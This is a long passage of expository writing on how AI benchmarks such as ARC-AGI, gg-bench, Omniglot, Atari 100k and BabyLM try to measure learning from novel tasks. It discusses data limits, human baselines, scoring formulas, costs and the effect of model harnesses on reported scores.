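Language models can also write the tasks. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to invent 1,000 two-player games and write a rulebook and code for each. They trained an opponent for every game by having it play against itself. They discarded games that crashed or never ended, and games in which no trained player could reliably beat the opponent, which left 126. In the resulting test, gg-bench, a model reads the written rules and is scored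 on how often it wins. Generating the games cost $1,162, so researchers can afford to replace them if they leak.

The games may resemble existing ones even though their rulebooks are new. Verma and colleagues used plagiarism software to compare the games' code with one another and found only moderate overlap, some of it from standard setup code, but they left comparison with existing games to future work. The weaker GPT-4o produced ten usable games from 1,000 attempts, eight of them near-copies of tic-tac-toe. Even in o1's set, one game has spells that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Verma and colleagues also published the generator, which helps researchers who need fresh games but gives developers an unlimited supply of practice. Chollet had advised against using tasks that allow unlimited practice.

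For AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuild 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam as short browser games. Human players then asked for corrections until each version worked, which took about half an hour per game. Players can also propose changes to the rules, and 90% of the games stay private.

The basic games are familiar by design, though the private code is new and some of the twists may be too. People who compared the copies with the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games. A model that has read guides to the original could start with a large advantage. Ying and colleagues accept this because they want a representative sample of the games people make for one another. ARC-AGI-3's designers avoid resemblance to existing games, which makes their games more novel but somewhat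 less representative.

### When a format becomes familiar

A type of task stops being new once developers can produce it themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this with the older puzzles. A developer asks a model to write more puzzles like the public ones and solve them, keeps the solutions that a checker confirms, trains the model on those, and repeats this until it has covered millions of puzzles. Each hidden puzzle still has its own rule, but that rule is now similar to many that the model has practised. The foundation suspects that such training produced part of the commercial models' gains on both tests.

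Two of ARC's design choices make such training easier. Each answer is either right or wrong, so checking is trivial, and developers can see from the published list of core knowledge what their practice puzzles need to cover.

The foundation responded by making the hidden tasks different in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public game, and the hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. This helps, but outsiders can't check for themselves how different the hidden games are. Developers also know the screen, the controls and the permitted concepts, so they can start making similar games to train on. The foundation plans to discount scores that come from such training "to the extent possible", but it can't discount much if companies don't disclose what they trained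 on, and they usually don't.

An early experiment suggests that games in one format can differ a great deal in how new they are to a model. Outside researchers built harnesses while working with three of the public games. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its memory and carries out its moves. The foundation then ran the harnesses on all the public games. On a variant of the game TR87, one harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. TR87 isn't one of the three games the foundation names as targets, so some of the preparation apparently carried over, at least to that variant, although the foundation concludes that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unseen games.

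Replacing the format restores some novelty for a while, but scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. The replacements are also coming faster. A little over five years passed between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and about one year between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

In 2019, Chollet proposed another approach, which defines novelty relative to a known starting point. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent examiner then tests how quickly it learns secret variants. A variant counts as new if the simplest program that plays the original perfectly would not play the variant perfectly. For example, an examiner could take a system trained on 16 characters in Dota 2 and measure how much practice it needs with characters it has never used. This works well for a system that has learned only from that game, but much less well for a language model, which may have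 been trained on text about every character before the test.

He also suggested replacing the fixed task generator with a "teacher" program that keeps learning and designs tasks that are new and challenging for each system, yet still solvable. The teacher would need outside material, such as real-world data, because a closed generator eventually runs out of variety. But systems' scores are hard to compare if each system gets tasks fitted to it. And if the teacher is itself a language model, as in gg-bench, it has probably learned from much of the same text as the models it is testing, so the games it produces may not be new to them.

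## Limiting how much the system may learn from beforehand

When testers give a system new tasks, they have to guess what it has already seen. They can instead give every entrant the same small amount of data or practice and compare how well the resulting systems perform. Researchers have run such tests on handwriting, video games and language, and some now train small models only on ARC puzzles.

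### One example of each character

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compares people with machines using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Omniglot has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and Greek. In the best-known test, the test-taker sees a drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, each drawn once by somebody else.

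People chose wrongly about 4.5% of the time, and a program called Bayesian program learning (BPL) about 3.3%. BPL treats a character as a short set of instructions for drawing it, covering which strokes to make and how to join them. Given one drawing, it searches for the instructions most likely to have produced it, then checks how well they explain the other drawing.

"One example" describes only the last step of learning, though. BPL had already been trained on 30 other alphabets to learn what pen strokes usually look like, and its designers had built in the idea that characters are made of strokes. The human participants had been reading and writing for years. Omniglot limits experience with each new character but does not control what the learner knew beforehand.

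The test also got easier over time. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum complained in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) that other researchers had changed the division between training and test characters. They also saw less progress on their other four tasks, including drawing new examples of a character. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), most published work mixes characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. On the original version, BPL had kept the best result among systems trained without augmentation (extra training examples made by altering existing ones).

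Omniglot is now a routine test for image classifiers. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites accuracies of 97.6% from 2018 and 98.7% from 2022 for choosing among 20 characters, and makes the task harder by using up to 60. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all the alphabets and trains on 1,298 characters, compared with 964 in the original split. It divides the pool by character, so a system can be trained on some letters of an alphabet and tested on the rest. None of these results can fairly be compared with the 4.5% error rate for people.

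### Two hours of play, or a childhood of words

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Atari 100k, a test that limits how much an agent can practise video games. The agent gets 100,000 moves in each of 26 old Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. Earlier agents had often trained on 200 million frames per game, or more than 38 days of play. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a professional games tester, who had also practised for about two hours, gets 100%.

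In 2021, Ye, Liu and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that EfficientZero had passed the tester, with an average score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. The median is more reliable because a few very high scores pull up the average. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves and uses those predictions to look ahead, so it gets more out of each real move. In 2023, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reported in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that their system had passed the human score without planning ahead. The paper ends by discussing what the next goal should be.

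Now that human performance no longer serves as a target, Atari 100k is mainly useful for comparing learning methods with one another. Even that comparison is imperfect, because although each agent starts fresh, its designers have known the same 26 games for years and can keep whichever design choices happen to suit them. The benchmark also limits only how much an agent plays, so the agent can study its recorded moves any number of times.

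BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, applies the idea to language. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, much of it from speech, dialogue and children's books. Judges then test the models on grammar and comprehension. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reported that the winning entries did better on the competition's tasks than models trained on trillions of words, though those tasks cover a small part of what people use language models for. Many entrants tried giving their models easy text before hard text, as one might with a child, but this mostly didn't work.

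In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu, Mueller and colleagues found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. Despite the limit on words, developers could still raise a model's score by training it on the same words many more times. The competition's 2025 rules therefore capped training at ten passes through the data.

### Models that have seen only ARC puzzles

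The ARC competitions allow any amount of training data, but a few researchers have chosen to limit theirs. They start with a small network with random weights and train it only on ARC puzzles and closely related ones, using no text.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to this approach. Its model, HRM, has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM has two connected modules, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, modeled on rhythms in the brain. An outer loop feeds the result back in so that the model can refine its answer several times.

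ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests of the system and its parts. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, a fall that ARC Prize considered on the high side of normal, since nobody had matched the difficulty of the two sets. It scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The brain-inspired part mattered little, because an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind language models) of the same size came within about five points. The outer loop mattered much more. A single refinement added 13 points, and eight loops doubled the score of one.

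Cutting the training data produced the more important result for a test of learning. HRM had trained on 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the answers it had to give for those. When ARC Prize removed the other 560, HRM's score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its skill therefore came from training on the solved examples in the puzzles it was tested on, and fairly little came from training on other puzzles.

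*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, updates the scratchpad six times, revises the draft, and repeats. It did slightly better, scoring 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Then a developer who blogs as mvakde reported in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026) that a plain transformer without such a loop matched TRM.

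| Model | Training puzzles | Score on public ARC-AGI-1 | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 960 | 40.3% | $148.50 for ARC Prize's run on 100 hidden puzzles |
| TRM | 960 | 44.6% | About 3 days on 4 high-end chips |
| mvakde's transformer | About 1,000 | 44% | 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card |
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle being solved | 20% | About 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card |

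Because the first three models had nearly the same data, comparing them could help rule out explanations. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) interprets the analyses of HRM as crediting repeated processing rather than the hierarchy. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a public version of TRM scored 38.25% after its first step and only 40.5% at the end. mvakde's result suggests that the loop isn't necessary, although it may well help within HRM's set-up. The transformer depended most on how it represented each cell's position and which puzzle a grid belonged to. Removing either representation cut its score to 24%.

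Work on looped models continues regardless. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists more than half a dozen descendants.

### What counts as training data

Wang and colleagues advertise HRM as learning from about 1,000 examples. That number is much less tidy than it sounds.

The developers train the network on up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle, which they make by rotating, reflecting, shifting or recolouring the grids. With 960 puzzles, that comes to nearly a million versions. These contain no new rules, but they teach the network that a rule usually still holds after a rotation or a change of colours. Augmentation is therefore a way for developers to supply, in the form of data, a prior that a person would already have. ARC Prize found that 300 versions per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000, and that even 30 came close.

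The same trick also helps during testing. TRM solves 1,000 versions of each puzzle, undoes the changes in its answers and submits the most common one. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured a score of 40% with this vote and 29.25% with a single attempt.

Training on the solved examples of the evaluation puzzles is legitimate, because every test-taker gets those examples. But unlike a person, HRM trains on all the puzzles together for hours before it answers any of them, and it no longer has the examples when it answers. Its input is then the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, and everything it learned about that puzzle's rule is stored under the label.

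TRM uses such labels too, and when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced them with blank or random ones, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The model never had the answers, so the drop isn't evidence that it memorised them. Without the label, it can't select which rule to apply. The limitation, which ARC Prize also points out for HRM, is that the finished network has to be trained again before it can attempt a puzzle it has no label for.

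The models are also larger than advertised, because the advertised sizes leave out the labels. TRM gives each version of each puzzle its own label, stored as 512 numbers that are adjusted during training. For 960 puzzles with 1,000 versions each, the labels contain up to about 490 million numbers, on top of the advertised 7 million. mvakde calls the 7 million figure misleading, with some justification, and uses one label per puzzle instead.

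Training on the unsolved test grids caused the most argument. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde reported that an earlier version scored 27.5% for $2. Its network learned to predict input grids as well as outputs, including the input grids of the test puzzles. The idea came from solving puzzles by hand, when mvakde would work out a rule from the examples and often correct it after looking at the test grid. Critics called this "training on test". The reply was that the answers stayed hidden and that any test-taker gets to look at the question. That seems right, and in any case the practice made little difference. The 44% version no longer does it, and putting it back gives about 40%.

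Training on many puzzles at once makes a much bigger difference. When mvakde trained the transformer on each puzzle separately, the score fell from 44% to 20%. CompressARC also scores 20%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training on a single puzzle with no other data. ARC Prize had guessed that HRM would score about 21% under the same restriction. So a network trained only on a puzzle's three or so solved examples, plus altered copies of them, can currently solve about a fifth of the public puzzles.

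CompressARC still starts with some knowledge of its task. Wang and colleagues call its network "carefully designed" and specific to ARC, because its structure already respects the symmetries of the grids. Its makers cut the data to almost nothing but put more knowledge into the design, which a limit on data does not restrict.

The 44% is somewhat uncertain, since mvakde reported it on public puzzles without outside verification. A network not trained on internet text can't have learned the answers from it. But ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share some puzzles, so a developer who adds the newer set to the training data has to filter out the shared ones, as mvakde acknowledges. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a design while watching its score on the same 400 puzzles also fits the design to those puzzles somewhat. HRM's score fell about nine points on hidden puzzles, and a similar drop here wouldn't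 be surprising.

### Whether a language model should be charged for its reading

Suppose a large language model finds a puzzle's rule from three solved examples, while a small network needs hours of training on hundreds of puzzles. The language model is far more efficient if the examiner counts only the data each system received for this task. But if the examiner counts all the data each has received since its weights were random, the language model has used trillions of words, while the small network has used a few thousand grids and their altered copies.

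The gap with people is just as large. The BabyLM organisers estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child hears. Word counts exaggerate the gap in total experience because they leave out everything a child sees, touches and tries, but they are still the most natural comparison for learning language.

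One way to defend the model is to treat pretraining, the initial training on this mass of text, as the counterpart of evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the connections in a newborn's brain so that it readily picks out objects and faces and acquires speech, and nobody counts those years as part of the child's own learning. Pretraining also happens once, before any particular task, and provides a starting point for later learning. On this view, the fair comparison begins when the model is given the new task, and a child should not be compared to a network with random weights.

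The analogy weakens because people inherit far less information than a model gets from pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 800 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. People have to learn French grammar and chess openings through education, which is a form of experience, but a language model already has both after pretraining.

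Pretraining data can also include the test itself, whereas evolution did not prepare anyone for ARC puzzles in particular. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted, so the model had probably been trained on plenty of ARC data.

Pretraining seems to supply a mixture of priors and experience. A general readiness to look for patterns is much like a prior, and knowledge of particular puzzle formats is much like experience, but nobody can separate them inside a finished model. The choice of label matters because Chollet's formula caps the penalty for priors but not the penalty for experience. An examiner who has to publish a figure would do best to give two, one for the data supplied with the task and one for all the data used to train the model from random weights, so that readers can see the difference.

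Chollet and colleagues find it odd that AI reasoning depends so heavily on what a model knows, because they think human reasoning is "not similarly bound to knowledge". An experiment with video games suggests the difference is smaller. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and fetches a key to open a door. They then made versions that kept the game's underlying structure but changed how things looked. Some versions replaced the familiar pictures with plain blocks of colour. Others used the background to hide which things were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different.

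People finished the original version in about two minutes, but took more than 20 with the familiar cues removed. The most general assumptions were especially important, for example that whatever stands out from the background is worth investigating, or that things that look the same will behave the same.

The players in both conditions had human learning ability, so the tenfold difference in speed came from how much prior knowledge they could use in the game. Some of the extra time may reflect confusion or boredom more than missing knowledge, since a screen of meaningless patterns is unpleasant to play. Even 20 minutes is well under the two hours that Atari 100k allows. But a human's two-minute time is much weaker evidence of raw learning ability than it seems, and a network that starts from random weights is being compared with a player who already has a lot of useful knowledge.

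### When to use a data limit

A fixed data budget is the right design for comparing learning methods. To find out whether a looped network learns better than a plain transformer, for example, a laboratory can train both on the same puzzles and score them on the same hidden set. The rules should also specify whether entrants may augment the data, how much computation they may use, whether they may train on the test inputs, and whether the system learns one task at a time or all of them together. On ARC, that last choice alone made a 24-point difference to the score of mvakde's transformer.

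The results hold only for about that amount of data. A method that performs best with 10 million words could do worse than others with 10 trillion, where learning as much as possible from each sentence matters less.

An examiner can't limit what a finished commercial model has learned, because the training is over and can't be undone or, in most cases, even inspected. The only option is to test the model on unfamiliar tasks, which are hard to keep unfamiliar. When a developer publishes both the model and its training data, an examiner can search the data for anything resembling the test, but few leading models are released this way.

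The two designs can share material. A puzzle set that has become too familiar to test commercial models can still test networks that have never seen it. mvakde has proposed using ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 this way and banning artificially generated puzzles. The 2025 competition winner relied heavily on generated puzzles and would have to start again without them.

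## Comparing systems with people: baselines, scores and test conditions

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. The two percentages measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the 99.9% compares the model's move count with a typical successful player's. The average person probably scores about 50% on the second measure. GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% on it when ARC Prize ran the model with different software.

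### The people behind "100%"

The human baseline for the original ARC puzzles is easy to interpret. Chollet and colleagues report that two people took the private test, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. They were probably better at the puzzles than most people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which criticizes how ARC Prize presents its human results, cites another study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

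The human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 on ARC Prize's leaderboard means that at least two people solved each puzzle. The 407 participants each tried about 33 test grids from a pool of 1,848, so nobody took the whole test, and there is no record of any person scoring 100%. Nine or ten people tried each of the 120 semi-private puzzles and an average of about 4.8 solved it, which suggests that the average person would score about 53%.

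That estimate could be too high, because ARC Prize counted people as having solved a puzzle with several test grids even if they got only one right. It could also be too low. Chollet and colleagues say that between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle, and if many puzzles had fewer than nine people trying them, a larger share succeeded than estimated. Either way, 100% is misleading beside a model's score. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9%, it appeared to be halfway to human performance, although it was about level with the average participant.

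Requiring two solvers also lets some very hard tasks through by luck. Suppose only one person in ten could solve a task, and ten people try it. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. That leaves a 26% chance that two or more succeed and the task qualifies. By the critique's count, more than 300 candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 had fewer than two solvers, so the designers wrote hard ones, and a few of similar difficulty probably qualified.

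ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of 342 attempts at the benchmark's 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80 and 2 of 14 finished bp35. Many players who didn't finish got most of the way. In bp35, for example, the ten best players each passed at least six of the nine levels. The hidden games are harder, so people may finish them less often.

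How hard the participants tried also affects these figures. ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could spend 20 minutes on a game before anyone prompted them to stop, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports a median of 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful attempts. Most people who failed therefore gave up early, which made sense because the next game might be an easier way to earn $5. With a larger reward for each game, more of them would probably have finished. But ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, as well as attempts of 30 moves or fewer, and both exclusions raise the success rate.

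### From moves to a score

Finishing a game earns a system only part of the credit, because ARC-AGI-3 also scores how few moves it needed. The foundation calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. At the launch in March 2026, the score for a completed level was:

level score = min(1, h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of moves the system made, and h is the human baseline, which at launch was the second-lowest number of moves any tester needed for the level. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

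Suppose a game has three levels, so that the weights add up to 6.

| Level | Human baseline | System's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 100% (capped) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 1% | 3 | 0.03 |

The game score is 1.53 ÷ 6, or 25.5%. The system completed every level, but it scored poorly on the one that carries half the weight.

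An official run would have ended sooner. Testing a commercial model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a system once it has made five times as many moves on a level as people need. On level 3 it would stop the system after 50 moves and record a zero. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about (1/5)², or 4%. Players must complete each level to reach the next, so a system stopped because it was slow to understand level 3 also loses any points it would have earned on level 4.

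ARC Prize changed two parts of the formula on April 14, 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline became the median player on each level instead of the second-best, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. In the example, level 1 would now score 115%, and the game score would be 28% if the baselines stayed the same. A game's score still can't exceed 100%, and it is also limited by the levels completed. A system that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays them.

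ARC Prize changed the baseline because the second-best result depended partly on lucky guesses. In at least one level, players could rule out the shortest route with an early choice they couldn't yet evaluate. ARC Prize raised the cap because someone could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

Together, it says, the changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. That is plausible for a model that scores close to zero, since even doubling its score adds very little, but it is surprisingly small for people. If the second-best player on a level took 10 moves and the median player took 15, somebody who took 20 would now score 56% on that level instead of 25%.

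The foundation also revised the scores it had published at launch:

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude moved from third place to first, and GPT-5.4's score fell. Neither change to the formula can explain that fall, because a higher baseline and a higher cap can only raise a given run's score. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the runs or the games. Differences of a few tenths of a point on this test are too unreliable to rank models by.

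### Objections to the formula

The foundation adapted its formula from a measure used in robot navigation, which gives a robot more credit for reaching its destination by a shorter path. The foundation added the step of squaring the ratio. Without it, a system that took twice as many moves as people would get 50%, which the foundation considers too generous.

The forum commenter momom2 objects that there is no good reason for the square, and that it makes the score informative only for systems close to human performance. The second complaint is largely right. In a game with six levels whose weights add up to 21, a system that plays the first level as well as people do and then gets stuck would score 1/21, or 4.8%. A system that completes all six levels but needs 4.6 times as many moves as people on each would score 4.7%, even though it has worked out the whole game and the first system has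 only got through the introduction. Readers could see this difference in the results for each level, but not in the total.

The square and the cap also lower the scores of ordinary people. Someone who takes 25% more moves than the baseline on a level loses 36 points, but someone who takes 25% fewer gains at most 15. A player who is typical overall but uneven will therefore average less than 100%. momom2 guesses from the foundation's graphs that the average person scores between 40% and 80%. OpenAI estimates 48% from the records of the public games.

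The median covers only the people who completed the level. If ten people try a level and four complete it, the third-fastest of those four sets the baseline. The baseline is therefore stricter than "the median person" suggests. It is also stricter in some games than in others, because people's move counts are sometimes close to the minimum possible and sometimes far above it, as momom2 points out.

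ARC Prize says a score of 100% means that an AI matched or beat the median player's efficiency on every level. This has not been strictly true since April, because extra credit on one level can now make up for a shortfall on another in the same game.

Another objection is that the test counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning. A system can therefore write a simulation of the game and try a thousand plans in it before making a real move. People could also stop and think, but not for hours, and they had no tools.

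Counting moves but not reasoning seems right for a test of learning. In Chollet's terms, a move provides experience because it gives the player new information about the game, whereas reasoning only makes better use of information the player already has. The distinction also matters in practice, because a chemist whose experiments each take a week would gladly run a computer overnight to avoid doing one of them.

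### Charging by the dollar

ARC Prize also reports cost, which reflects the reasoning that a count of moves leaves out. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each result's score against its cost per task. For commercial models, the cost is essentially what the company charges for the text the model reads and writes.

At the end of 2025, higher scores on ARC-AGI-2 cost much more per task. ARC Prize lists 24% at $0.20 per task for the competition winner, 37.6% at $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% at about $30 for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly. The Gemini-based system scored a little more than twice as high as the competition winner, at about 150 times the price. The comparison is rough because the competition uses a separate hidden set of tasks and limits entrants' computing power.

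Comparisons of cost also go out of date quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares two models that both scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-preview, from December 2024, cost $200 per task. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49 per task, about 400 times less.

In a game, a model can cost less to run when it reasons for longer. Companies let users choose a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from medium to max increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the bill from $48,090 to $26,098. ARC Prize explains that the model needed fewer moves, so the harness called it less often. Cost and number of moves therefore partly measure the same thing, at least for this model at these prices.

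People are still cheaper than AI at these games. Each participant tried about nine games in a session, so ARC Prize paid at most about $19 per game. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. On ARC-AGI-2 the AI was cheaper. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, while ARC Prize paid its human testers $5 for each task they solved. Both human figures are what ARC Prize paid to attract volunteers, which may have little to do with what the work is worth.

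### What the harness keeps between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the game Pokémon FireRed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the harness was responsible for much of the low score.

On each turn, the official harness sent the model the current screen as text, along with a record of earlier turns. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a reply that ended with a move. The harness made the move, added the reply to the record and discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and any notes in its replies, but not the plans and rejected guesses that had led to them. OpenAI found that the model was working out the game again before every move.

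The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens. People need around 50 moves to complete the sixth level of the game vc33, so the harness could delete the start of a level before a model finished it.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings it already used in its products. One, retained reasoning, passes the model's earlier private reasoning back to it on each turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long record instead of deleting the oldest part. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text.

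GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the public games, but it is often compared with the 7.8% from the hidden ones. The official harness gave 13.3% on the public games, so the different settings nearly tripled the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the 38.3% with a score from the hidden games, the 30.2% achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The hidden games are harder, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the average person.

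OpenAI mainly argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings that customers use. The human tests support this. ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information, which may be true of the instructions, but people could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, while the AI's reasoning was discarded after every move.

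The best defense of ARC Prize is that the instructions told the model its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a system that adapts well could have written down everything it would need. It is reasonable to test whether a model does this, but that ability is different from working out how a game works, and a score of 7.8% doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that someone built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. An extreme case is software written to solve one known game. He allows general settings that every customer of a company's API can use, as long as nobody developed them for this test. (An API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model.)

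For GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. These are the results on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
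|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by 24 points with the Standard harness and barely changed it with the Provider Adapter. This may be because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must reconstruct it on each turn, and extra effort helps with that. The differences among the Provider Adapter scores are probably noise, since the highest came from the second-lowest of the four effort settings.

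ARC Prize also reports that the model used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure apparently comes from the Provider Adapter run, because a model playing that efficiently would almost certainly have scored higher than 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than human solvers.

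These were the highest scores so far, after a very fast rise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Score on the hidden games |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.37%, or 0.50% after the April revision |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
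| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Only the harness changed in the last row, so that row doesn't show further progress between models. A comparison of models should stop at 62.7%, and even that is valid only if the official harness worked the same way for the earlier models.

### Fairness between companies

Testing every model with the same software can still put some at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, using the same software for both companies' models put only OpenAI's at a disadvantage.

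Letting each company use its own settings may make comparisons between companies unequal. Live Science reports criticism that the Provider Adapter harness is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it. This criticism is compatible with Chollet's condition that the settings be available to everyone, because any OpenAI customer can turn them on, but only for OpenAI's models. Chollet concedes that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

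Much of a model's score can come from its harness, the software around it. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran the same model on the public games through two general-purpose harnesses, neither of which had access to the games' rules or source code. One scored 20.54% for $774 and the other 8.25% for $5,674. The gap may somewhat overstate the better harness's advantage, because Karten built it himself and tested it on games that anyone can study.

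Chollet's rule is also hard to enforce. An outsider can check whether a setting is available to all customers, but not whether its developers designed it with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol was a fairly clear case, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A company that designs its next compaction method after a year of seeing ARC-AGI-3 scores in the news will be harder to judge.

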